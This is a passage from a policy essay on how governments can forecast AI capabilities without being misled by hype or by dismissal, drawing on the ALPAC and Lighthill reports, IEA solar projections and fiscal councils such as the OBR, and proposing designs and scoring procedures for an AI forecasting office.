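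The British government now requires such adjustments, which it calls optimism-bias uplifts. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), officials must raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits from the start. They should base the size of these adjustments on their own organisation's past errors, and reduce them as they deal with particular risks. Officials without records of past errors can use the generic figures in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The highest recommended uplift to capital costs is 44 per cent for ordinary civil engineering and 200 per cent for equipment and development projects, the category that includes new technology.

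The size of the uplift depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's overruns look large partly because he measures from early estimates, before planners have settled what they will build. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that governments use those early estimates to decide whether to build. Flyvbjerg's argument is more useful to a minister, who needs to know how wrong the estimate she is using is likely to be.

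A ministry could treat developers' forecasts the same way. Suppose it collected forty old forecasts and found that milestones typically took 1.5 times as long as the developer had predicted, and that a fifth took more than three times as long. A forecast of 12 months would then become 18 months, with a one in five chance of more than 36. The ministry would have to include forecasts that have not yet come true, because leaving them out would make developers look more accurate than they are.

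But it could not apply the same uplift to everybody. Transport cost estimates mostly err in one direction, while the direction of error in AI forecasts depends on the forecaster and the question. Amodei and Musk named dates that were too early, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave far too low a probability to AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Moving the superforecasters' dates later to correct for optimism would have made them less accurate.

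### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasts being repeatedly too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, publishes scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In 2010 it projected about 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world reached that figure in early 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted successive editions and showed that, year after year, the IEA's main scenario had annual installations staying roughly flat while the actual number kept climbing.

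The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario included only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it was bound to be too low if China and others later did more to support solar power. The OBR defends its borrowing figures in a similar way. The defence is partly right, but policy does not explain the whole error. The IEA also had to assume how quickly panels would become cheaper, and it repeated the same kind of mistake for more than a decade without correcting for it. It also publishes explicit forecasts of renewable power, and in December 2022 it raised its five-year forecast by almost 30 per cent from the previous year's, its largest revision up to then.

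Calling a figure a scenario also doesn't stop people from using it as a forecast. A ministry that needs one number for 2030 will take the central one, whatever caveats the introduction contains. The British and OECD scenarios for AI in 2030 have no probabilities, so they are open to the same misuse, and their errors can be excused in the same way. The IEA could have avoided much of the argument by publishing a probability range beside each scenario and explaining every year how much of the error came from policy and how much from its assumptions about technology.

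This case suggests that relying on cautious official forecasters is not a safe way to guard against hype. Solar capacity grew about elevenfold between early 2015 and the end of 2024, doubling roughly every three years. A forecaster who expected each year's installations to resemble the last would have seemed sensible each year but badly underestimated growth over the whole period.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

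American agencies began funding machine translation research in the 1950s, mainly to read Russian science, and had spent about $20 million by the mid-1960s. In 1964 the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. The other six members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation.

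The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), thoroughly assessed the translation available at the time. The committee found that the government had no shortage of human translators. It had people rate translations for clarity and accuracy, and concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as people. It also wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but did not specify what would count as useful or set a date for looking again.

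That forecast soon looked too strong. The US Air Force began using Systran to translate Russian in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins between English and French. Readers accepted rough translations when they would otherwise have had none, or when the vocabulary was narrow. Good machine translation of ordinary text, a harder task, did not arrive until the 2010s, so the committee was right about that for several decades.

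American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for more than a decade. The committee had recommended support for computational linguistics and for tools to help human translators, but funders acted more readily on its criticism. John Hutchins, the field's main historian, judged in 1996 that the committee had been right to be sceptical about quality and to call for basic research. He faulted it for considering only the needs of American agencies and scientists and ignoring those of business and other countries. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who managed translation research for the Air Force, had been much harsher at the time, accusing the committee of hostility and of using obsolete figures.

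The committee judged the systems it tested fairly. Agencies made the dismissal error later, when they treated a finding about 1966 as if it also applied to the 1970s. That would have been harder to do if the committee had recommended repeating the tests in 1971.

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has described how the Pentagon's research agency resumed funding this research in the 1980s. Pierce had complained that researchers in speech recognition, a neighbouring field, were attracting money through "glamour and deceit". The agency answered such doubts by giving every team the same task and data and having a neutral government laboratory score the results. Officials could then see whether programs were improving without trusting the people they were paying, much as they can today through the UK's AI Security Institute.

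### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill for advice on funding requests from AI researchers. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge who had not worked on AI. Working without a committee, he read and consulted for a couple of months and wrote a short survey. The council published it in 1973 with comments from four other scientists, including Donald Michie, the leading AI researcher at Edinburgh.

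Lighthill divided the field into automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain, and work meant to connect the two, mostly on robots. He approved of the first two and thought the third had failed. His main technical point was that programs faced a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows far too quickly as a problem gets larger. This was a real weakness of the programs of the day. He also reported that respected scientists had written to him predicting machines of general human-level ability in the 1980s and machines cleverer than humans by 2000, and he was right not to believe them.

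Lighthill expected that over the next 25 years automation and brain modelling would do well as parts of other subjects, while AI would break up as a single field. That forecast has proved poor. John McCarthy, an American founder of the field, objected in 1974 that Lighthill had left out the study of intelligence as a subject in itself, whether in brains or machines. Geoffrey Hinton, whose later work on neural networks in North America helped produce today's models, was a student at Edinburgh when the report appeared.

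Historians disagree about how much damage the report did. Jim Howe, who worked at Edinburgh, described a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which the government started because it feared Japanese competition. But Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no general "AI winter" in the 1970s, since the field kept growing internationally. Both can be right, because a British funding council could damage research in Edinburgh without slowing it much in California.

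In a 2020 archival study, Jon Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on his apparently independent report. Agar also traced the report's criticism to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had no shares or grants at stake, so a modern disclosure form would have revealed neither influence. Publishing the council's letters to him and giving him a co-author who disagreed would have helped.

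Lighthill was more wrongly dismissive than ALPAC, because he used the failures of existing programs to argue that a whole line of research had little future. Even so, an official in 1973 would have had a more accurate view of the next ten years by believing him than by believing his most excited correspondents.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

Frankel could detect a bias because he had data from up to 33 countries, including 179 budget forecasts at the three-year horizon. When the OBR reviewed its first 13 years, it had 27 forecasts to examine, each containing dozens of figures. By contrast, AGI will arrive at most once, and people may argue for years about whether it has. No statistics office is responsible for deciding when AI can do most economically useful cognitive work, so a government that commissions a forecast has to appoint somebody to decide.

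An annual report on errors is still possible if it covers things that can be measured soon, such as time horizons, success rates on the UK institute's tests and the price of a given level of performance. Forecasting six such measures every quarter would give 24 results a year, though one good model can shift all six at once. As the 2022 tournament suggested, a good score on these short-term forecasts would be a weak guide to who is right about 2040.

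Reference classes are even harder to transfer to AI. Edinburgh's consultants could compare their project with dozens of finished railways, but there is no similar set of completed AI revolutions. Each of the OECD's four scenarios comes with a precedent, and the choice of precedent nearly determines the forecast: a forecaster who chooses aircraft speeds will expect AI to stall, while one who chooses computer chips will expect it to keep improving. An adviser should therefore show the minister what several precedents imply, and apply numerical uplifts only to sources with enough scored forecasts of their own.

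The OBR's right of access would also need changing. It covers government information, which is what a budget forecaster mostly needs, but companies hold much of the best evidence about AI. An AI forecaster with the same right could read the Treasury's files, but companies such as OpenAI could refuse to share theirs.

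## Six designs tested against hype and dismissal

A government could organise its advice on what AI will be able to do in six ways. Its leader could consult company heads, or it could appoint an advisory council, rely on an expert assessment panel, build an in-house unit with its own test data, pay a panel of forecasters and score their accuracy, or set up an independent office modelled on a fiscal council. Nobody has tried all six on the same question, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on how similar bodies have worked, and they assume no extra safeguards.

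| Design | Access to private information | Independence from companies | Independence from the government of the day | Speed | Accountability for errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader consulting company heads | High, but the companies choose what to share | None | None | Days | None | Almost nothing |
| Advisory council appointed by the executive | High if executives are members, otherwise low | Depends on the members | Low | Months | Low | Low |
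| Expert assessment panel | Low; relies on published research | Fairly high | High if experts control the text | A year or more | Low; gives few dated probabilities | Moderate |
| In-house unit with test data | High for the models it tests | Medium; needs the companies' cooperation | Low | Days to weeks | Medium; publishes results but few forecasts | Roughly $10m (US) to $80m (UK) a year |
| Scored forecasting panel | Low | Fairly high | High if an outside body runs it | Days | High | About €1m a year |
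| Independent forecasting office | Low unless the law grants it | High | High | Weeks | High | About €5m a year |

The last two costs are rough estimates. A hundred forecasters paid €100 an hour for five hours a month would cost €600,000 a year, plus staff to write and judge the questions. An office of 30 people at €150,000 each would cost €4.5 million if it did no testing of its own.

### Proposals for a forecasting office

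The closest published proposal comes from a British report for the think tank Policy Exchange. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, de Minckwitz (2025) warned that the state was badly matched to the speed of technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the report calls for an Office for Superintelligence, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, that would advise public bodies and audit the government's preparedness. The office would need some idea of what is coming to do that audit, so scored forecasts would be a natural addition. Kanishka Narayan, who endorsed the report, has since become Britain's AI minister.

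The OBR has already estimated that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period (Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025)). When the Treasury was asked to commission an AI impact assessment from the OBR, it replied that such judgements were for the OBR to make (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). But a productivity forecast is a poor substitute for a capability forecast, because AI could match most office workers in 2030 and hardly affect productivity until 2035, and a security ministry would need to know the earlier date.

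American proposals would mostly enlarge the Commerce Department's testing centre. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) wants Congress to give the centre $50–100 million a year. The centre would send security officials a quarterly report on AI competition and receive voluntary, confidential reports from companies about where AI is heading. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, wants at least $84 million a year for the centre, with some of its staff working inside AI companies. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also proposes a government response meant to suit a range of timelines.

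Mahmood argues that a small office could have foreseen AI's demand for electricity years ago, because "straight lines on graphs could have told us the future". That is easier to see once the trend has held. Passenger aircraft speeds also followed a straight line in the 1950s, but that trend did not last. His point about the difficulty of hiring technical staff is more convincing. Most federal technical posts paid at most $195,200 in 2025, while he puts the median pay of software engineers in the industry above $500,000. An independent office paying €150,000 would have the same difficulty.

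Both think tanks also give the testing centre jobs that fit badly with forecasting. Mahmood wants it to be a "front door" through which companies ask the government for help, and the Institute for Progress wants it to sign contracts with companies, including subsidies for their safety research. A body that helps companies get what they want should not also be the main judge of how fast their products will improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

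### Test one: an announcement before the budget

Suppose a government has to decide whether to guarantee €6 billion for power stations that would supply data centres, and whether to spend €50 million on preparations such as hiring model testers and planning retraining. The guarantee is worthwhile only if the chance that AI will be able to do most office work within two years is above 60 per cent, while the preparations are worthwhile if it is above 5 per cent. The best available estimate is 20 per cent, so the government should pay for the preparations and refuse the guarantee.

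Eight weeks before the budget, the heads of three developers announce that AI will reach this level within two years. If their joint announcement is as weak a signal as one company's "soon" in the earlier calculation, the estimate rises only to 23 per cent, and neither decision should change.

A leader who relies on the company heads never receives the 20 per cent estimate. She hears three well-informed people agree, and nobody in the room has a reason to point out that the three share a stake in the answer. She probably approves the guarantee. If she also repeats the date as her own expectation, as von der Leyen did in 2025, her officials will find it hard to question later.

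An advisory council could slow her down, but the government would largely settle the council's forecast by choosing its members. Of the first 13 members of Trump's science council, 12 were executives and investors. That council would probably support the guarantee, which would benefit some of their companies. A council of academics who think AI is overrated might oppose the preparations as well as the guarantee.

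An assessment panel would have published its latest report before the announcement, so the excitement could not have affected it. But if the report found that progress might slow, continue or accelerate, the developers and the finance minister could each quote the part they liked. The panel might be able to issue a short brief in time, but this would help only if it included a probability.

The in-house unit would have the best evidence. Within days it could report how well current models do office tasks, and it might have seen an unreleased model. Governments without such a unit are at a disadvantage. Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* notes that European policymakers often depend on outside sources, which makes technical claims harder to assess. But the unit's tests would not show what models will do in two years. The unit also needs the same three companies to give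 it their next models, so contradicting them in public would be awkward. Its minister may not want to publish the results if he has already welcomed the announcement.

A scored panel could raise its estimate from 20 to 23 per cent within a week, but the people writing the budget might never see the new figure. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the typical reader as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. It reports a competition in which entrants used the Swift Centre's forecasts for five AI scenarios to write advice for such officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes adding crowd forecasts to the briefings that American agencies already receive. Either approach would put forecasts in front of ministers, though they could still ignore them.

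Ministers would find an independent office harder to ignore if the law gave its forecast a role in the budget. Laura van Geest, who used to run an independent forecasting bureau in the Netherlands, told the UK Parliament that the Dutch government has to use the bureau's macroeconomic forecast. An AI office with that status could make the finance ministry plan on 23 per cent. But if the companies had based their announcement on an unreleased model, 23 per cent might be far too low, and an office with no right to see the model could not find out.

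### Test two: a disappointing release

Now suppose that instead of the announcement, there is a heavily promoted model that seems only slightly better than the last one, which is how many commentators saw GPT-5. A new adviser who has long called AI overrated recommends cancelling the preparations. If such a release would happen 40 per cent of the time when the capability was within two years and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, the estimate falls from 20 to 14 per cent, and the preparations are still worthwhile.

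The adviser has a reasonable argument about waste. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution, and that the losses from acting too early are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. She may well find items to cut from the €50 million. But to justify cancelling all of it, she would have to show that the probability was below 5 per cent.

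The company heads would defend the preparations poorly. They want the power stations but gain little from government testers. After a bad launch, the leader may also no longer trust them. She would then listen to the adviser instead, replacing one source that has a stake in the outcome with another. A council might resist, unless the government put the adviser in charge of it.

An assessment panel's slowness is useful here because its next report will cover a year of models, so one weak release will hardly affect its conclusions. But the government might cancel the preparations before the report appears.

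The in-house unit could test the new model and show whether it was on trend, which would be the best reply to the adviser. But the €50 million pays for the unit's own testers, so the adviser can fairly call the unit an interested source. The government could also stop the unit from publishing, as the Trump administration reportedly did with the American centre's reports on leading models.

A well-calibrated forecasting panel would publish 14 per cent, but some panels might publish a figure that is too low. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the results. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. If a panel also underestimated progress and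 published 4 per cent, the government could cite that forecast to justify a dismissal error.

An independent office could make ministers explain the cancellation to parliament. But such offices can be wrong for years. Aikman's *Make the OBR boring again* calls the OBR "repeatedly – and somewhat heroically – optimistic" about productivity. An AI office that was too cautious for as long would do more harm than a cautious columnist, because ministers would have to plan on its forecast. It could reduce this risk by publishing a scored panel's estimate next to its own and explaining any large gap.

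The government can also choose preparations that are easier to defend. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports strong agreement among experts on "no-regrets" steps, which help even without confidence about timelines. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers twenty policy options chosen to work in scenarios ranging from a plateau to AI that automates its own improvement. Hiring model testers is easier to justify across these scenarios than retraining workers for jobs that may not change.

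### Six procedures for any design

Sources with a stake in the forecast should testify but not vote, so that a company's hopes do not become the official forecast. The evidence from drug committees is mixed, but an AI benchmark offers a more direct warning. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems were not told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance, according to Sarma and colleagues. The rule's drawbacks are that company scientists could not help weigh the evidence and some might refuse to appear.

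Every forecast should have a resolution criterion and a public score. This rule would have kept "approach human reasoning" from being presented as a forecast in a speech, and scoring showed Steinhardt which forecasters were too low. The main drawback is the time it takes. The economist Jason Abaluck gives a template in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A forecast has to state the condition it depends on, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place, and the role AI must have played. One of his examples is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 without stronger safeguards. For a forecast about office work, someone would also have to choose the tasks and judge the results.

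Publishing dissenting estimates prevents a panel from hiding disagreement behind vague wording. There is little evidence that this improves decisions, but it is clearly feasible. Pouget and colleagues recount that Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the interim International AI Safety Report published a short dissent calling the report's tone "excessively negative". A probability would have been more useful. However, ministers can pick the estimate they like best, so they should have to explain any choice other than the central one.

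Governments should revise their forecasts on a fixed schedule, because if they revise after every launch they will overreact to some launches, as commentators did to GPT-5. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and Mahmood's quarterly schedule seems about right. A quarterly forecast can still be three months out of date when something important happens, so forecasters could publish an expected range of results for each test in advance and revise early only if a result falls outside it.

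Early and late forecasts should face the same burden of proof. People who predict rapid progress usually have to defend themselves, while someone who says "not for decades" can seem prudent without giving a reason. In the two tests, raising the estimate from 20 to 60 per cent would require evidence six times as likely if the developers were right as if they were wrong. Lowering it from 20 to 5 per cent would require evidence nearly five times as likely if the adviser was right as if she was wrong. Eminent forecasters should meet the same standard as everyone else. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timelines that could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts. Holding everyone to this standard takes extra work, which unpaid academics may refuse to do. Officials also have to remember that two forecasts held to the same standard need not be equally likely.

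Appointments and funding need protection, or a government can silence forecasters whose numbers it dislikes. Congress has created several advisory bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the law that set it up. Britain would need a new law to abolish the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the Institute for Government notes, but the OBR's money still comes through the Treasury. Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) recommends setting the OBR's budget separately and adding members to the committee that runs it, to oversee key assumptions.

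The foundation also applies academic estimates to Britain's current debt and calculates that bodies like the OBR save the country £37–55 billion a year in borrowing costs. An AI office could not promise similar savings, because lenders do not base interest rates on forecasts of AI capability. Protection also makes it harder to remove a bad forecaster. A single fixed term of five years would limit the damage.

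### Access, safe questions and averages

One objection to independent bodies is that they cannot see what companies know. The Institute for Progress lists some of the missing information, including the gap between internal and public models, the research tasks that companies delegate to AI, and how they divide their computing power. It thinks companies should publish most of this voluntarily, which would let companies choose what outsiders learn. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, wants developers to share more information with the government and whistleblowers to have better legal protection. That protection would help an independent office too, because a company is less likely to mislead it if an employee can safely correct the record.

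Abaluck goes further, proposing that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next one to twelve months. To protect trade secrets, the models would run on secure systems with no outbound internet connection and would release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators.

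AI forecasters are not ready yet. Abaluck finds that the best models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. He sensibly wants their accuracy established first on events that happen often, such as model releases and the test scores of unreleased models.

In the riskier part of Abaluck's plan, a high enough probability would trigger a pause in development. Companies would then have a strong reason to hide their research notes, and he proposes fines, bans and criminal penalties to deter them. Governments might also pressure whoever ran the models, just as finance ministries have met deficit rules by changing their forecasts. Abaluck would still use forecasts because a test detects a dangerous capability only once it exists, which may be too late. A government could compromise by letting a forecast trigger an inspection but requiring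 a test result before it orders a pause.

An independent office could also ask each developer for a sealed forecast of its next model's scores on agreed tests, and open it after the release. This wouldn't require access to any company's records, and within a few releases the office would know whose predictions to trust. It would have to run the tests itself on the released version. Sarma and colleagues note that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and that this version differed substantially from the released one.

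Critics of scoring worry that forecasters will choose safe questions. A panel that gives 98 per cent to a near-certain event will usually get a Brier score of 0.0004, which looks excellent but shows no skill if a simple trend line also gave 98 per cent. If the trend line gives 50 per cent on a harder question, the panel gives 60 and the event happens, the panel's score of 0.16 looks much worse, but it beats the trend line's 0.25 by more than a third. Officials should therefore compare scores with a simple baseline, and somebody other than the forecasters, such as a parliamentary committee, should choose the questions. ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI models forecast, already adjusts its scores for the difficulty of each question.

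Nobody can score forecasts for 2040 in time to help governments decide whether to trust them. Sarma and colleagues suggest tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, but they consider using those scores to weight longer forecasts an unsolved problem. An office should publish its long-range estimates separately, so that nobody assumes a good short-term record applies to them.

Averaging can also hide the forecasts that matter most. Suppose eight forecasters put the chance of a dangerous capability at 5 per cent, two put it at 60 per cent, and preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 10 per cent. The government should prepare if it uses the mean, which is 16 per cent, but not if it uses the median, which is 5 per cent. Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting team, trims the extremes and takes the geometric mean of the odds. With the highest and lowest answers dropped, that method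 gives about 7 per cent here. An office should therefore publish the individual estimates, without names if necessary, and ask the two forecasters at 60 per cent what they know that the others do not.
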